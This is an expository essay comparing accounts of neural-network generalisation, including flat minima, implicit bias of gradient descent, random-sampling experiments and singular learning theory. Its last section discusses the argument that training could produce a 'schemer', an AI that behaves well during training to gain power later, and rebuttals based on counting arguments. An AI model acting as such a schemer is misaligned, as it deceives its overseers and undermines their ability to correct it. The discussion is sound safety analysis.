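Another problem, reported in *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), is that a leading PAC-Bayes measure, which depends on how much random change a network's weights tolerate, gave nearly identical values for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. A measure based on the probability that random weights fit the training data ranked the three tasks correctly. Louis helped develop that measure as part of the simplicity-bias account, so the result is evidence for a rival theory as well as against flatness. However, the measure ignores how the network was trained, so it cannot explain why one training method works better than another.

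### A limit on what any measure can do

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of these failures are unavoidable for any estimate of a network's error that uses only the training data and the function the network learned.

Suppose a network can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of 1,000 images, and we train it on 500 of them. One training method returns a particular labelling h whenever h fits the training data, and h is correct, so this method's error is zero. Another method picks at random from all the labellings that fit. On average it mislabels half of the 500 unseen images, an error of 25% over all 1,000. If both methods return h, someone who sees only h and the training data has to give the same estimate of the method's average error in both cases, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 12.5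 percentage points in one of them. Earman's theorem about theories with the same observable consequences relies on similar reasoning.

If a network could fit any labelling of at least twice as many examples as it trains on, no such estimate can always be accurate to within about 1/8. Knowing the training method helps, but Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if a method learns certain tasks well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every possible task.

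Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about which published measures the theorem covers. Sharpness depends on the weights as well as the function, and the weights may contain traces of how the network was trained. They also allow that sharpness might work well for networks that gradient descent trains from random weights. So flatness can still be a reliable guide under the theorem, but only because of something about the training method or the data, and a complete explanation has to include what that is.

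### Making minima flatter on purpose

Changing sharpness and measuring the effect on generalisation should give better evidence than a correlation. Rescaling the weights changes sharpness but has no effect on generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method published in 2021, looks more promising for the flat-minima account. At each step it finds a nearby change to the weights that raises the loss a lot, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss at the changed weights. Networks trained this way usually end up in flatter minima and do better on test data.

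However, SAM changes the whole course of training, not just the sharpness of the final network. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks and found three outcomes. In some cases, flatness provably guarantees good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the ones that sharpness-minimising methods find. In the rest, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the methods still find networks that generalise well. Flatness alone cannot explain this third outcome, so better test results after SAM do not show that flatness caused them.

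If a method that reduces sharpness brought no improvement, that result would also be hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can remove the implicit bias of gradient descent. Ordinary training may therefore already have been reducing sharpness without the method.

### Sharp minima that generalise better

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained one set of networks on 60 images of handwritten digits and another on 60,000, including the original 60. Both sets fitted the 60 images, but the first labelled about 67.5% of test images correctly and the second 97.7%.

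They then compared the minima using the loss on just those 60 images. They moved each trained network's weights in 500 random directions until the loss reached 0.1, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. The networks with only 60 training images had much larger volumes, meaning they were in flatter minima, but they generalised far worse. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

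The volume estimates are rough because they miss places that a straight line from the minimum can't reach, and because a few long directions dominate the result. But the difference also showed up in the average and shortest distances for handwritten digits, so it probably isn't an artefact of the method.

Networks at most sharp minima still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the networks ended up in smaller regions and generalised poorly. When they kept the data fixed, SAM and smaller batches generally led to larger regions and better test results, as earlier researchers had found. So flatness goes with good generalisation when the training method varies, but with bad generalisation when the amount of data varies. Jiang and colleagues could not have seen this reversal in their main comparison, because all 2,187 networks learned from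 the same images.

A defender of flat minima can fairly reply that the better networks had information from 59,940 extra images. Someone with only 60 images can't tell the sharp minimum that generalises well from the many that don't, and may do best to choose a flat one. Fan and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that extra data rule out the flat minima that generalise badly, leaving a previously sharp one as the largest that remains. On this view, flatness may help explain which minimum training finds, but it doesn't explain why more data improve the result.

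Pakman and colleagues note that Fan and colleagues use "volume hypothesis" for a claim about the size of individual low-loss regions, not about the share of all weight settings fitting the training data that also generalise well. Many small regions could together fill more space than a few large ones, so measuring that share requires methods other than measuring individual regions, such as sampling weights at random.

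Fan and colleagues also studied "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Their networks learned arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the volume around the solution steadily shrank, meaning the solution became less flat. Other researchers have found that networks become easier to compress during grokking, which is a sign of simplicity. Simplicity was supposed to make flatness valuable, but these results indicate that a solution can be simple without being flat, just as a short computer program can stop working if one changes a single character.

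### When researchers can change the measure

Another 2025 paper on grokking, by Ting Han and colleagues and cited in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), has a title that begins "Flatness is necessary". The two papers need not contradict each other, because networks can become sharper on one measure and flatter on another. But "flat minima generalise better" therefore makes no definite prediction until someone chooses a measure.

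Researchers are still looking for better measures of flatness. Two recent attempts are *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) and *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026). Improving a measure after a counterexample is legitimate. Adaptive sharpness had a good reason behind it and was definite enough for Andriushchenko and colleagues to test on new networks, where it failed. The claim that *some* measure of flatness explains generalisation is much harder to test, because its supporters can answer every failure with a new definition. In Deutsch's terms, that claim is easy to vary, unlike a theory that specifies one measure.

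The best remaining case for flat minima relies on how training works. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, describes the link between flatness and generalisation as subtle but argues that training dynamics reinforce the flat-minima account. Each small batch gives a slightly wrong estimate of the slope. These errors tend to be largest in the directions where the loss curves most, so they push the weights out of sharp minima more readily than out of flat ones. According to the review, certain kinds of label error can reverse this tendency. The mechanism is a reason to expect ordinary training to find flat minima, but whether they generalise still depends on the data.

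## Does good generalisation come from gradient descent or from the network itself?

If flatness does not explain why training finds networks that generalise, gradient descent may have an implicit bias towards those networks for some other reason. Another possibility is the volume hypothesis, that such networks are so common that almost any method of fitting the data would find one.

We can test the two views against each other by finding a network without gradient descent. We draw all of its weights at random, check whether it fits the training data, and start again if it doesn't. Researchers call this "guess and check", and the first network that fits is a random sample from all the weight settings that fit. Such networks should do clearly worse on new data than trained ones if good generalisation comes from gradient descent, and about as well if the volume hypothesis is true. Several of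 the experiments below found an intermediate result, with these networks doing better than chance but worse than trained ones.

### What gradient descent prefers

The clearest theorem about implicit bias comes from Daniel Soudry and colleagues, who published it in 2018. It concerns classifiers with no hidden layers. Suppose one has a single input x and answers "yes" when wx + b is positive. Its training data are a "no" at x = 0 and a "yes" at x = 4, so any threshold between 0 and 4 fits. A common choice of loss for each example is the logistic loss,

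ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is wx + b if the correct answer is "yes" and −(wx + b) if it is "no". This loss gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights after both answers are right. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly e^(−m). If m is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. The examples nearest the threshold therefore decide where it goes, and it ends up halfway between them, at x = 2.

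Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. A support vector machine is designed to find this boundary, but gradient descent approaches it even though the loss contains no term for the margin.

Suppose the true boundary is at x = 2 and new cases are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Gradient descent mislabels almost none of them, while a threshold picked at random from that range mislabels a quarter on average. If the true boundary is at 0.5, gradient descent mislabels 37.5% and a random threshold mislabels 39% on average, so the advantage of gradient descent nearly vanishes.

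Which solutions gradient descent favours depends on the loss and the network. According to *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021), it favours small weights with squared-error loss. Mathematicians have also extended the margin result to some neural networks. But proving that gradient descent favours certain solutions does not show how much of a deep network's success depends on this tendency.

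### Guessing until the network fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues fitted networks to data without gradient descent. They used a version of LeNet, an early image network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew every weight at random between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes of image from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training examples. They could not use many more because the number of guesses needed to fit the examples grows exponentially. Tossing a coin for each label would match all 32 labels only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

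The network was large enough that Chiang and colleagues could find weights with which it labelled every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Yet the networks they found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that volume alone could explain generalisation from small amounts of data.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others that had a similar training loss, after rescaling the weights so that larger weights alone could not lower the loss. In slides titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that without matching losses, stochastic gradient descent would do "much much better", because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

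Slides for a 2023 conference talk, *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, show that they also tried 100 to 1,000 examples from ten classes. Guessing was no longer possible, so they used methods that never calculate a slope, such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. These methods did about as well as stochastic gradient descent. But pattern search does not sample at random from the networks that fit the data, and it may be biased towards some of them. Chiang and colleagues accept that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

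Damien Teney and colleagues found in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that the results for guessing still hold with a different loss function, but not with a network designed to have no bias towards simple functions. This suggests that guessing works because of how the network turns weights into functions.

In 2022, Jonas Geiping and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether training needs the noise from the small random batches of stochastic gradient descent. They trained networks without random batches, adding explicit penalties to the loss, and got comparable results. So the noise is not essential, but their method still followed the slope of the loss and might have kept gradient descent's other biases, if it has any.

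Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guessing experiments and found that Chiang and colleagues had trained their comparison networks from initial weights that were too large for LeNet. Weights between −1 and 1 produce very high scores, so the loss is almost zero as soon as all the labels are right. The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. This factor is 0.27 when m = 1 and 0.00005 when m = 10. Training therefore nearly stopped once the networks fitted the data, before it could widen their margins.

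Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 guessed ones that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessed ones 82.8%. With the standard starting weights, which depend on the size of each layer, trained networks averaged 96.3%. Guessed networks did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in one of these layers by a positive number changes the scores but not which label scores highest.

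A further experiment is harder for a defender of the volume hypothesis to answer. Peleg and Hein guessed networks until they found some that fitted the training data perfectly, then trained those networks by gradient descent. Nearly all got better at labelling new images. Gradient descent therefore moved them to better places *within* the region that fits the data, as we would expect if something like the margin theorem applies to these networks.

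Even so, the network itself contributed a great deal. Chance accuracy is about 50%, so guessed networks achieved 32.8 of the 46.3 percentage points by which trained networks beat chance. But they made more than four times as many errors as trained networks.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of three types of network. Widening the layers improved trained networks but made little difference to guessed ones. Adding layers made guessed networks worse, while trained ones got worse or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the network itself. Their comparisons of guessed and trained networks used at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10, and they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

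### Estimating the volume without guessing

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) studied a small network that had to separate points on a spiral, with a method physicists use to count arrangements of atoms too rare to find by chance. Entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy, so an entropy that is higher by 5 means about 150 times the volume. Among weights that fitted the training data, entropy was highest where test accuracy was very high.

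Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks, with training sets of 40 points on a spiral, 250 handwritten digits, 730 houses and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. They simulated the weights as if they were moving molecules, and estimated the volume of weight space that gives each combination of training loss and performance on new data. At low training loss, the largest volume generally belonged to networks that did at least as well on new data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. They call this a "high-entropy advantage".

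This supports the volume hypothesis more strongly than Chiang and colleagues' results did, since a typical network that fit the training data sometimes generalised better than a trained one. But the advantage was more pronounced in narrower networks, according to the abstract of the published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). In one task, it had faded by a width of 1,000 units.

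### What happens as networks get wider or deeper

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies width and depth mathematically in a simplified problem called matrix factorisation. The learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. In the experiments, the learner got 15 measurements of a five-by-five table. Many tables fit 15 measurements, but the hidden one had a simple structure that mathematicians call rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Such a table has only nine independent numbers, so the measurements can be enough for a learner that favours simple structure.

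The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices of weights, which act as layers. In a product of two matrices, each entry is a sum of k terms, where k is the width. If the weights are random, the entries behave more like independent draws from a bell curve as k grows. Measuring some aspects of the table then gives no information about the others. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as a result, guess and check gets worse as the width increases, until it does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table in some of the same cases. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, theirs is the first proof that guessing can be worse than gradient descent.

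Depth has the opposite effect. Suppose each layer doubles lengths in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another. Ten layers stretch the first direction 1,024 times as much as the second, so their product is almost a table of rank one. A product of many random layers also tends towards rank one, even though the layers don't all stretch in the same direction. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases, provided that the hidden table also has rank one.

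That proviso matters because the preference for rank one comes from the network, and the theorem assumes a task that suits this preference. The theorem also requires layers that only multiply and add, and an extra step that keeps the product's size fixed. The width theorem covers more kinds of unit, but not ReLU units, the common type that passes on a total only if it is positive. It also keeps the required closeness of fit constant as the width grows, so it leaves open whether a stricter standard at each width could make guessing work.

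*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) makes a different argument, for networks with ReLU units. Suppose that a small network with five units in each layer could explain the data, and that it sits inside a larger network with 100 units in each layer. The other 95 units in each layer can be switched off if a negative constant keeps their totals below zero. Between two layers there are 10,000 weights, and 9,500 of these multiply the output of a unit that is off, so they can have any value without changing what the network does. Of the other 500, 25 must stay close to their values in the small network, and 475 must stay close to zero so that the unused units remain off.

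Each small network therefore corresponds to a huge volume of large ones that do almost exactly the same thing. Madhow and Wang use this to prove an upper limit on the error of a random fitting network. If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples, the limit is roughly proportional to

wdWD / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this limit. The proof extends to training data with some wrong labels, although the limit is then higher.

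Madhow and Wang's limit does not contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues. It improves with more data, but it also gets worse as the width grows, and it guarantees nothing if W increases while n stays the same. Madhow and Wang call random selection the "dumbest possible" learning rule and study it to isolate what the network contributes. They do not show that it matches gradient descent.

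### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Peleg and Hein had found that random networks that fit the data were clearly worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues had found that they were often as good or better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that one experiment used at most 32 examples and the other up to 2,500. They set out to measure what happens in between, using 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. With ten classes, guessing was hopeless, because random labels would match even 30 images only once in 10³⁰ attempts.

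They made the counting easier by using binary weights, which can only be +1 or −1. Their base network had 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that label A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q.

An ordinary random walk through the settings would spend nearly all its time among the commonest kinds of network. The Wang–Landau method, which physicists introduced in 2001, makes the walk avoid whatever it has already seen often:

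1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and calculate the new values A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate for the present combination of A and Q by f, and add one to a count of visits to it.
5. When the counts are nearly equal, reset them to zero, replace f by its square root, and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

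A case with ten settings, eight bad and two good, shows why this works. A walk that picks settings at random is on a bad one 80% of the time, so the estimate for bad settings grows faster. Once that estimate is four times the one for good settings, the walk accepts only a quarter of the proposed moves from good to bad. It then visits both kinds equally often, and the 4 to 1 ratio of the estimates matches the true ratio of eight to two.

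Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. They searched only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a band around the most common value. The longest run took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

For each training set, they found the test accuracy shared by the most networks that fit the training data perfectly. The number of such networks falls so steeply on either side of this accuracy that random sampling would almost certainly produce a network close to it. They then trained the same networks with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. With 30 MNIST training images, the base network scored 28.5% by random sampling and 58.7% by gradient descent. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%.

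They repeated this with a deeper network, which had an extra layer, and a wider one, which had twice as many units in one layer. The table gives gradient descent's lead over random sampling, in percentage points, when each step used the whole training set.

| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
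| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrank in every row between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it grew for the deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues also trained all the networks with small random batches, and the lead grew in three of those six cases, though by only about a point. Results varied by several points between training runs, so chance may explain these exceptions. Training on the whole set at once did better than small batches in 16 of 18 comparisons, which is further evidence that gradient descent's effectiveness doesn't come from batch noise.

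Networks that fit 30 training examples had a fairly wide range of test accuracies, while those that fit 600 were concentrated much more tightly around the most common accuracy. Gradient descent still found networks that scored well above that accuracy, and those must make up an extremely small share of the weight settings that fit the data.

### How far data size explains the contradiction

Pakman and colleagues conclude that both sides were reporting real effects at different data sizes. When data are scarce, many poor networks fit them, and the bias of gradient descent is essential for finding a good one. More examples rule out more of the poor networks, so a typical network that fits the data gets closer to a trained one. The two explanations are therefore complementary, and how much each contributes depends on the amount of data.

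The direction of this trend is convincing, but its apparent size depends on the measure. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 examples and 83% with 600. But it made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. When two methods both approach 100% accuracy, the gap between them in percentage points must shrink, even if one still makes twice as many errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio of errors fell from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

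Data size also cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found their advantage with 250 handwritten digits, while Pakman and colleagues still found random sampling 8 to 17 points behind with 300. Yang and colleagues' digit network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training example, whereas Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250 per example, all of them binary. Perhaps the result depends on how tightly the data constrain the weights, rather than on the number of examples alone. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage is greater in narrow networks, but nobody has varied these two factors separately across the whole range.

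The effect of width is still unclear. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random sampling in five of six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein found little change, and Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing gets worse with width in their simplified problem. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences to the particular networks and datasets. They also caution that binary networks of this size are unlike the ones people normally use, and that they did not aim to model large-scale training. Six hundred images is about 1% of MNIST, so the experiment does not show whether the gap eventually closes with more data.

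### Whether volume explains anything

Pakman and colleagues object to the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined", although their results give it a larger role as data increase. Whether a network generalises well depends on the data it is later given, so the network and its training set do not determine which weight settings count as good. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on new photographs from farms but badly on ones from beaches. The volume of "good" settings therefore depends on which photographs are used. Once we specify the new data, saying that most networks that fit the training data do well on the new data only restates that randomly chosen ones generalise.

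Chiang and colleagues' wording, quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), is open to this objection. They proposed that "good hypothesis classes" occupy larger volumes, but gave no way to identify the good ones before testing them. By contrast, researchers can measure a bias towards simple functions without test data.

The objection is fair as far as explanation goes. But the hypothesis still makes a testable prediction, since random sampling could have matched gradient descent in Peleg and Hein's experiments and did not. The prediction that random networks will do "about as well" needs a definite margin, because without one a score of 75.0% against 88.5% could be judged a success or a failure. Explaining why random networks succeed also requires explaining why useful functions take up so much of the weight space. For ReLU networks, part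 of the reason is that whenever a small network would do, the extra units can be switched off, as Madhow and Wang do, which leaves most of the weights free.

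## Is it irrational to advocate one account of why deep learning generalises?

Premise 1 of Deutsch's argument for irrationality requires incompatible theories that explain the same facts equally well. Most pairs of accounts of deep learning don't meet this condition. Some use different names for the same quantity. Others describe causes that can work together, since a network may favour simple functions while gradient descent finds unusually good solutions among them. Where two accounts do conflict, experiments have sometimes already favoured one.

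### One quantity under several names

Imagine a network with only 1,000 possible settings of its weights, all equally likely. Eight settings fit the training data. Six of those eight do well on new data and two do badly. The probability that random weights fit the data, P(U), is therefore 0.008. Mingard and colleagues identify P(U) with what Bayesians call the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data before any training. It appears in several of the theories:

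- In the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the limit on error rises with ln(1/P(U)), which here is ln 125, or 4.83.
- Wilson uses bounds that depend on KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far a distribution Q over the solutions departs from the prior P. If Q is spread evenly over the eight settings that fit, the probability of each rises from 1/1,000 to 1/8, and KL(Q‖P) is again ln 125.
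- In singular learning theory, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−nL) over random weights, where L is the loss and n the number of examples. If we treat any training error as infinitely bad, that average is P(U), and the free energy is 4.83.
- Someone who guesses weights until they fit needs 125 attempts on average. Pakman and colleagues treat this number as the effective size of the set of functions that guessing chooses from.

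These expressions are equal, so no evidence could support one over another. Norton suspected that theories we can easily prove equivalent are one theory in two formulations, and he is right about this quantity.

The volume hypothesis also claims that more of the eight settings do well than badly. If two did well and six did badly, P(U) would still be 0.008, but the hypothesis would be false. The flat-minima account depends on where the settings are. If the two bad ones are side by side and each of the six good ones is on its own, the volume hypothesis is still true, but the flattest solution is a bad one.

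### The dispute over singular learning theory

In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Jesse Hoogland (2023) recommended singular learning theory to AI safety researchers. The "trick" is that many settings of the weights give the same function. Hoogland's best argument is that the theory extends a classical formula for weighing a model's fit against its complexity. The classical formula adds a penalty of (d/2) ln n for a model with d weights fitted to n data points, but its derivation fails when different weights give the same function. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ and includes the old formula as a special case.

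That is a good reason to prefer the theory to the classical formula. Hoogland also wrote that it "feels meatier" than other explanations of generalisation, which is a reason to look into it but hardly to believe it. The post also lists several objections, of which the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent worried Hoogland most.

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on the simplicity-bias account, replied in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that a low λ means only that many nearby weights give almost the same function, not that the function is simple. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights for polynomials up to x⁴, in which the constant term is a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. Skalse argued that, given one data point at (1, 1), the theory favours x⁴ over simpler solutions.

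The example does not quite work. Around both x⁴ and the constant 1, the weights can move in ten independent directions without changing the function. But a smaller learner makes the same point. Let a single weight w choose among the functions

f(x) = w³ + (1 − w³)x⁴,

all of which pass through (1, 1). At w = 0 the function is x⁴, and at w = 1 it is the constant 1. The coefficients stay within 0.001 of those for x⁴ as long as w is between −0.1 and 0.1. To stay equally close to the constant, w has to be within about 0.0003 of 1, a range 300 times narrower. Measured against each function in turn, λ is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant, so this learner prefers the complicated function. If we swap w³ and 1 − w³, it prefers the simple one. Singular learning theory describes both learners correctly. By itself, it could have accommodated networks that generalised badly as easily as networks that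 generalise well.

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet separated the question of how a model with so many weights *can* generalise from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first, but only reduced the second to why λ is low for networks trained on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet added that some people had come to believe the theory had settled the second question, and accepted that enthusiasts' writing had helped mislead them.

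Hoogland replied that the polynomial learner was a pathological case. In some networks, the graph of output against input is a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions leave more joints free to slide, so they should have a lower λ. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that it depends on how networks turn weights into functions and does not follow from the general theorems.

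By the end, the two sides disagreed about little except which approach was more promising. To explain why networks generalise, singular learning theory needs the main claim of the simplicity-bias account, that simple functions take up more of the weight space. Yet the published summary of a 2025 talk by Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still states that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. By Murfet's distinction, that is true only if it means that the theory explains how they can generalise.

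The two approaches can also give different answers when data are limited. Suppose that the volume of weights within a tolerance ε of one solution is 1,000ε², and the volume around another is ε. The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, the first volume is 0.1 and the second is 0.01. With 10,000, they are 0.00001 and 0.0001. The leading term in singular learning theory depends only on the exponent of ε, so it favours the second solution in both cases, which is wrong with 100 examples. Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that such errors can be very large for networks with many weights. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data the approximation needs, and that it had worked surprisingly well in small models. On this point the two accounts do conflict, and experiments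 can decide between them.

### Could the account have explained the opposite?

Some accounts of deep learning do better than others by Deutsch's standard, which counts against explanations that are easy to adapt to fit anything.

Wilson explained "double descent" after it had already been observed. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. Wilson argues that extra weights at first give the network more ways to fit the noise. Once it can fit all the training data, further weights increase the share of flat, compressible solutions, so training finds them more easily. This may well be correct, but Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. If error had kept rising with size, the same theorems would have held, and someone could have explained the rise by saying that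 larger networks compress badly.

Wilson's own discussion of a 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop shows how much depends on the prior. Bishop used the marginal likelihood to argue that the data support a polynomial with a moderate number of powers better than one with very many. Wilson objects that Bishop's prior expected the weights on all powers to be about equally large. If x is 2 and a typical weight is 1, the tenth power contributes about 1,000, so the prior expects wild curves. If the typical weight shrinks fourfold with each power, the tenth contributes only about 0.001, and extra powers do no harm. Both calculations are sound Bayesian reasoning, and they reach opposite verdicts on large models. (Wilson did not invent the second prior to rescue neural networks. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had studied a similar one in 2000.)

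Mingard and colleagues put the simplicity-bias account to a riskier test when they used a prior they had measured in networks with random weights to predict how complex the functions of trained networks would be. If networks with a weaker bias towards simple functions had learned simple tasks just as well, nobody could have defended the account by choosing a more convenient prior.

Elton suggests applying Deutsch's standard separately to each type of network, with a fixed number of weights. Judged this way, the account is hard to vary, at least for networks small enough to sample. For large networks, researchers must estimate the prior indirectly, which leaves more room for adjustment.

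### How researchers make their case

Wilson argues in a position paper, a type of article that openly advocates a view, that nobody needed to rethink generalisation. One reason is that older models behave in the same way. A Gaussian process, a close relative of the kernel machine, can fit CIFAR-10 images perfectly even when some labels are wrong, and still do reasonably well on new images. Another reason is that the bounds distinguish true labels from random ones, which Zhang and colleagues had required of any measure of generalisation.

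These are good reasons to prefer PAC-Bayes bounds to classical measures that penalise a model merely for being *able* to fit noise, but they don't favour the bounds over the simplicity-bias account, which Wilson also draws on. Wilson adds that deep learning is not fully understood, and that the way networks develop their own features really is distinctive.

Wilson goes too far in one place, citing the guessing experiments of Chiang and colleagues as support for the claim that generalisation does not need the biases of stochastic optimisation. Trained networks did much better in later experiments, so the claim holds only if a much weaker result counts as generalising.

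Other advocates recommend a line of research without claiming that one explanation is already the best. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training with precise predictions and stated limits. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws relating performance to scale, and training settings that researchers can work out on a small model and transfer to a large one. They also admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Their evidence is a reason to pursue the programme, which is mostly what they ask for, although their title also predicts that such a theory will exist.

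*Quick Paper Review* (2026) was sceptical of the stronger forms of that promise and reported widespread pessimism about deep learning theory, even among people who used to work on it. Three days later, the same reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* (2026), after rereading many of the papers and finding some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks much more interesting than expected.

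### Counting arguments about scheming AI

What training favours also matters in a dispute about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) asked whether an AI might be a "schemer", performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the AI was goal-directed, understood its own situation and was somewhat better than humans.

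One of Carlsmith's arguments is based on counting goals. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well during training so that it could pursue that goal afterwards, whereas an AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer and no known reason why it would avoid them all.

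Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every possible pair of numbers, and about 10^430,096,561 of them agree with all the examples. Nearly all of those get nearly every other sum wrong, yet the network did well on new sums. They blame the principle of indifference, which treats every function as equally likely. They put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

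The parody refutes a count of *functions*. Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended corrected versions of the argument in the comments. The natural correction is to count settings of the weights instead. If the simplicity-bias account is right, far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks can learn to add. Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are then the same consideration, because a goal with a short description leaves spare bits that can take any value.

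This repairs the form of the argument but does not establish its conclusion. Suppose that one trustworthy goal takes 12 bits to specify, that each of 100 scheming goals takes 20, and that every extra bit halves a goal's share of the weight space. The trustworthy goal then has 2.6 times the share of all the scheming goals combined. If the scheming goals take 18 bits each, they have 1.6 times the share of the trustworthy one. A difference of two bits therefore reverses the result, and nobody can measure the goals of a real system nearly that precisely. Even an exact count would not give the probability that training produces a schemer, because gradient descent does not pick at random from the weights that fit the training data.

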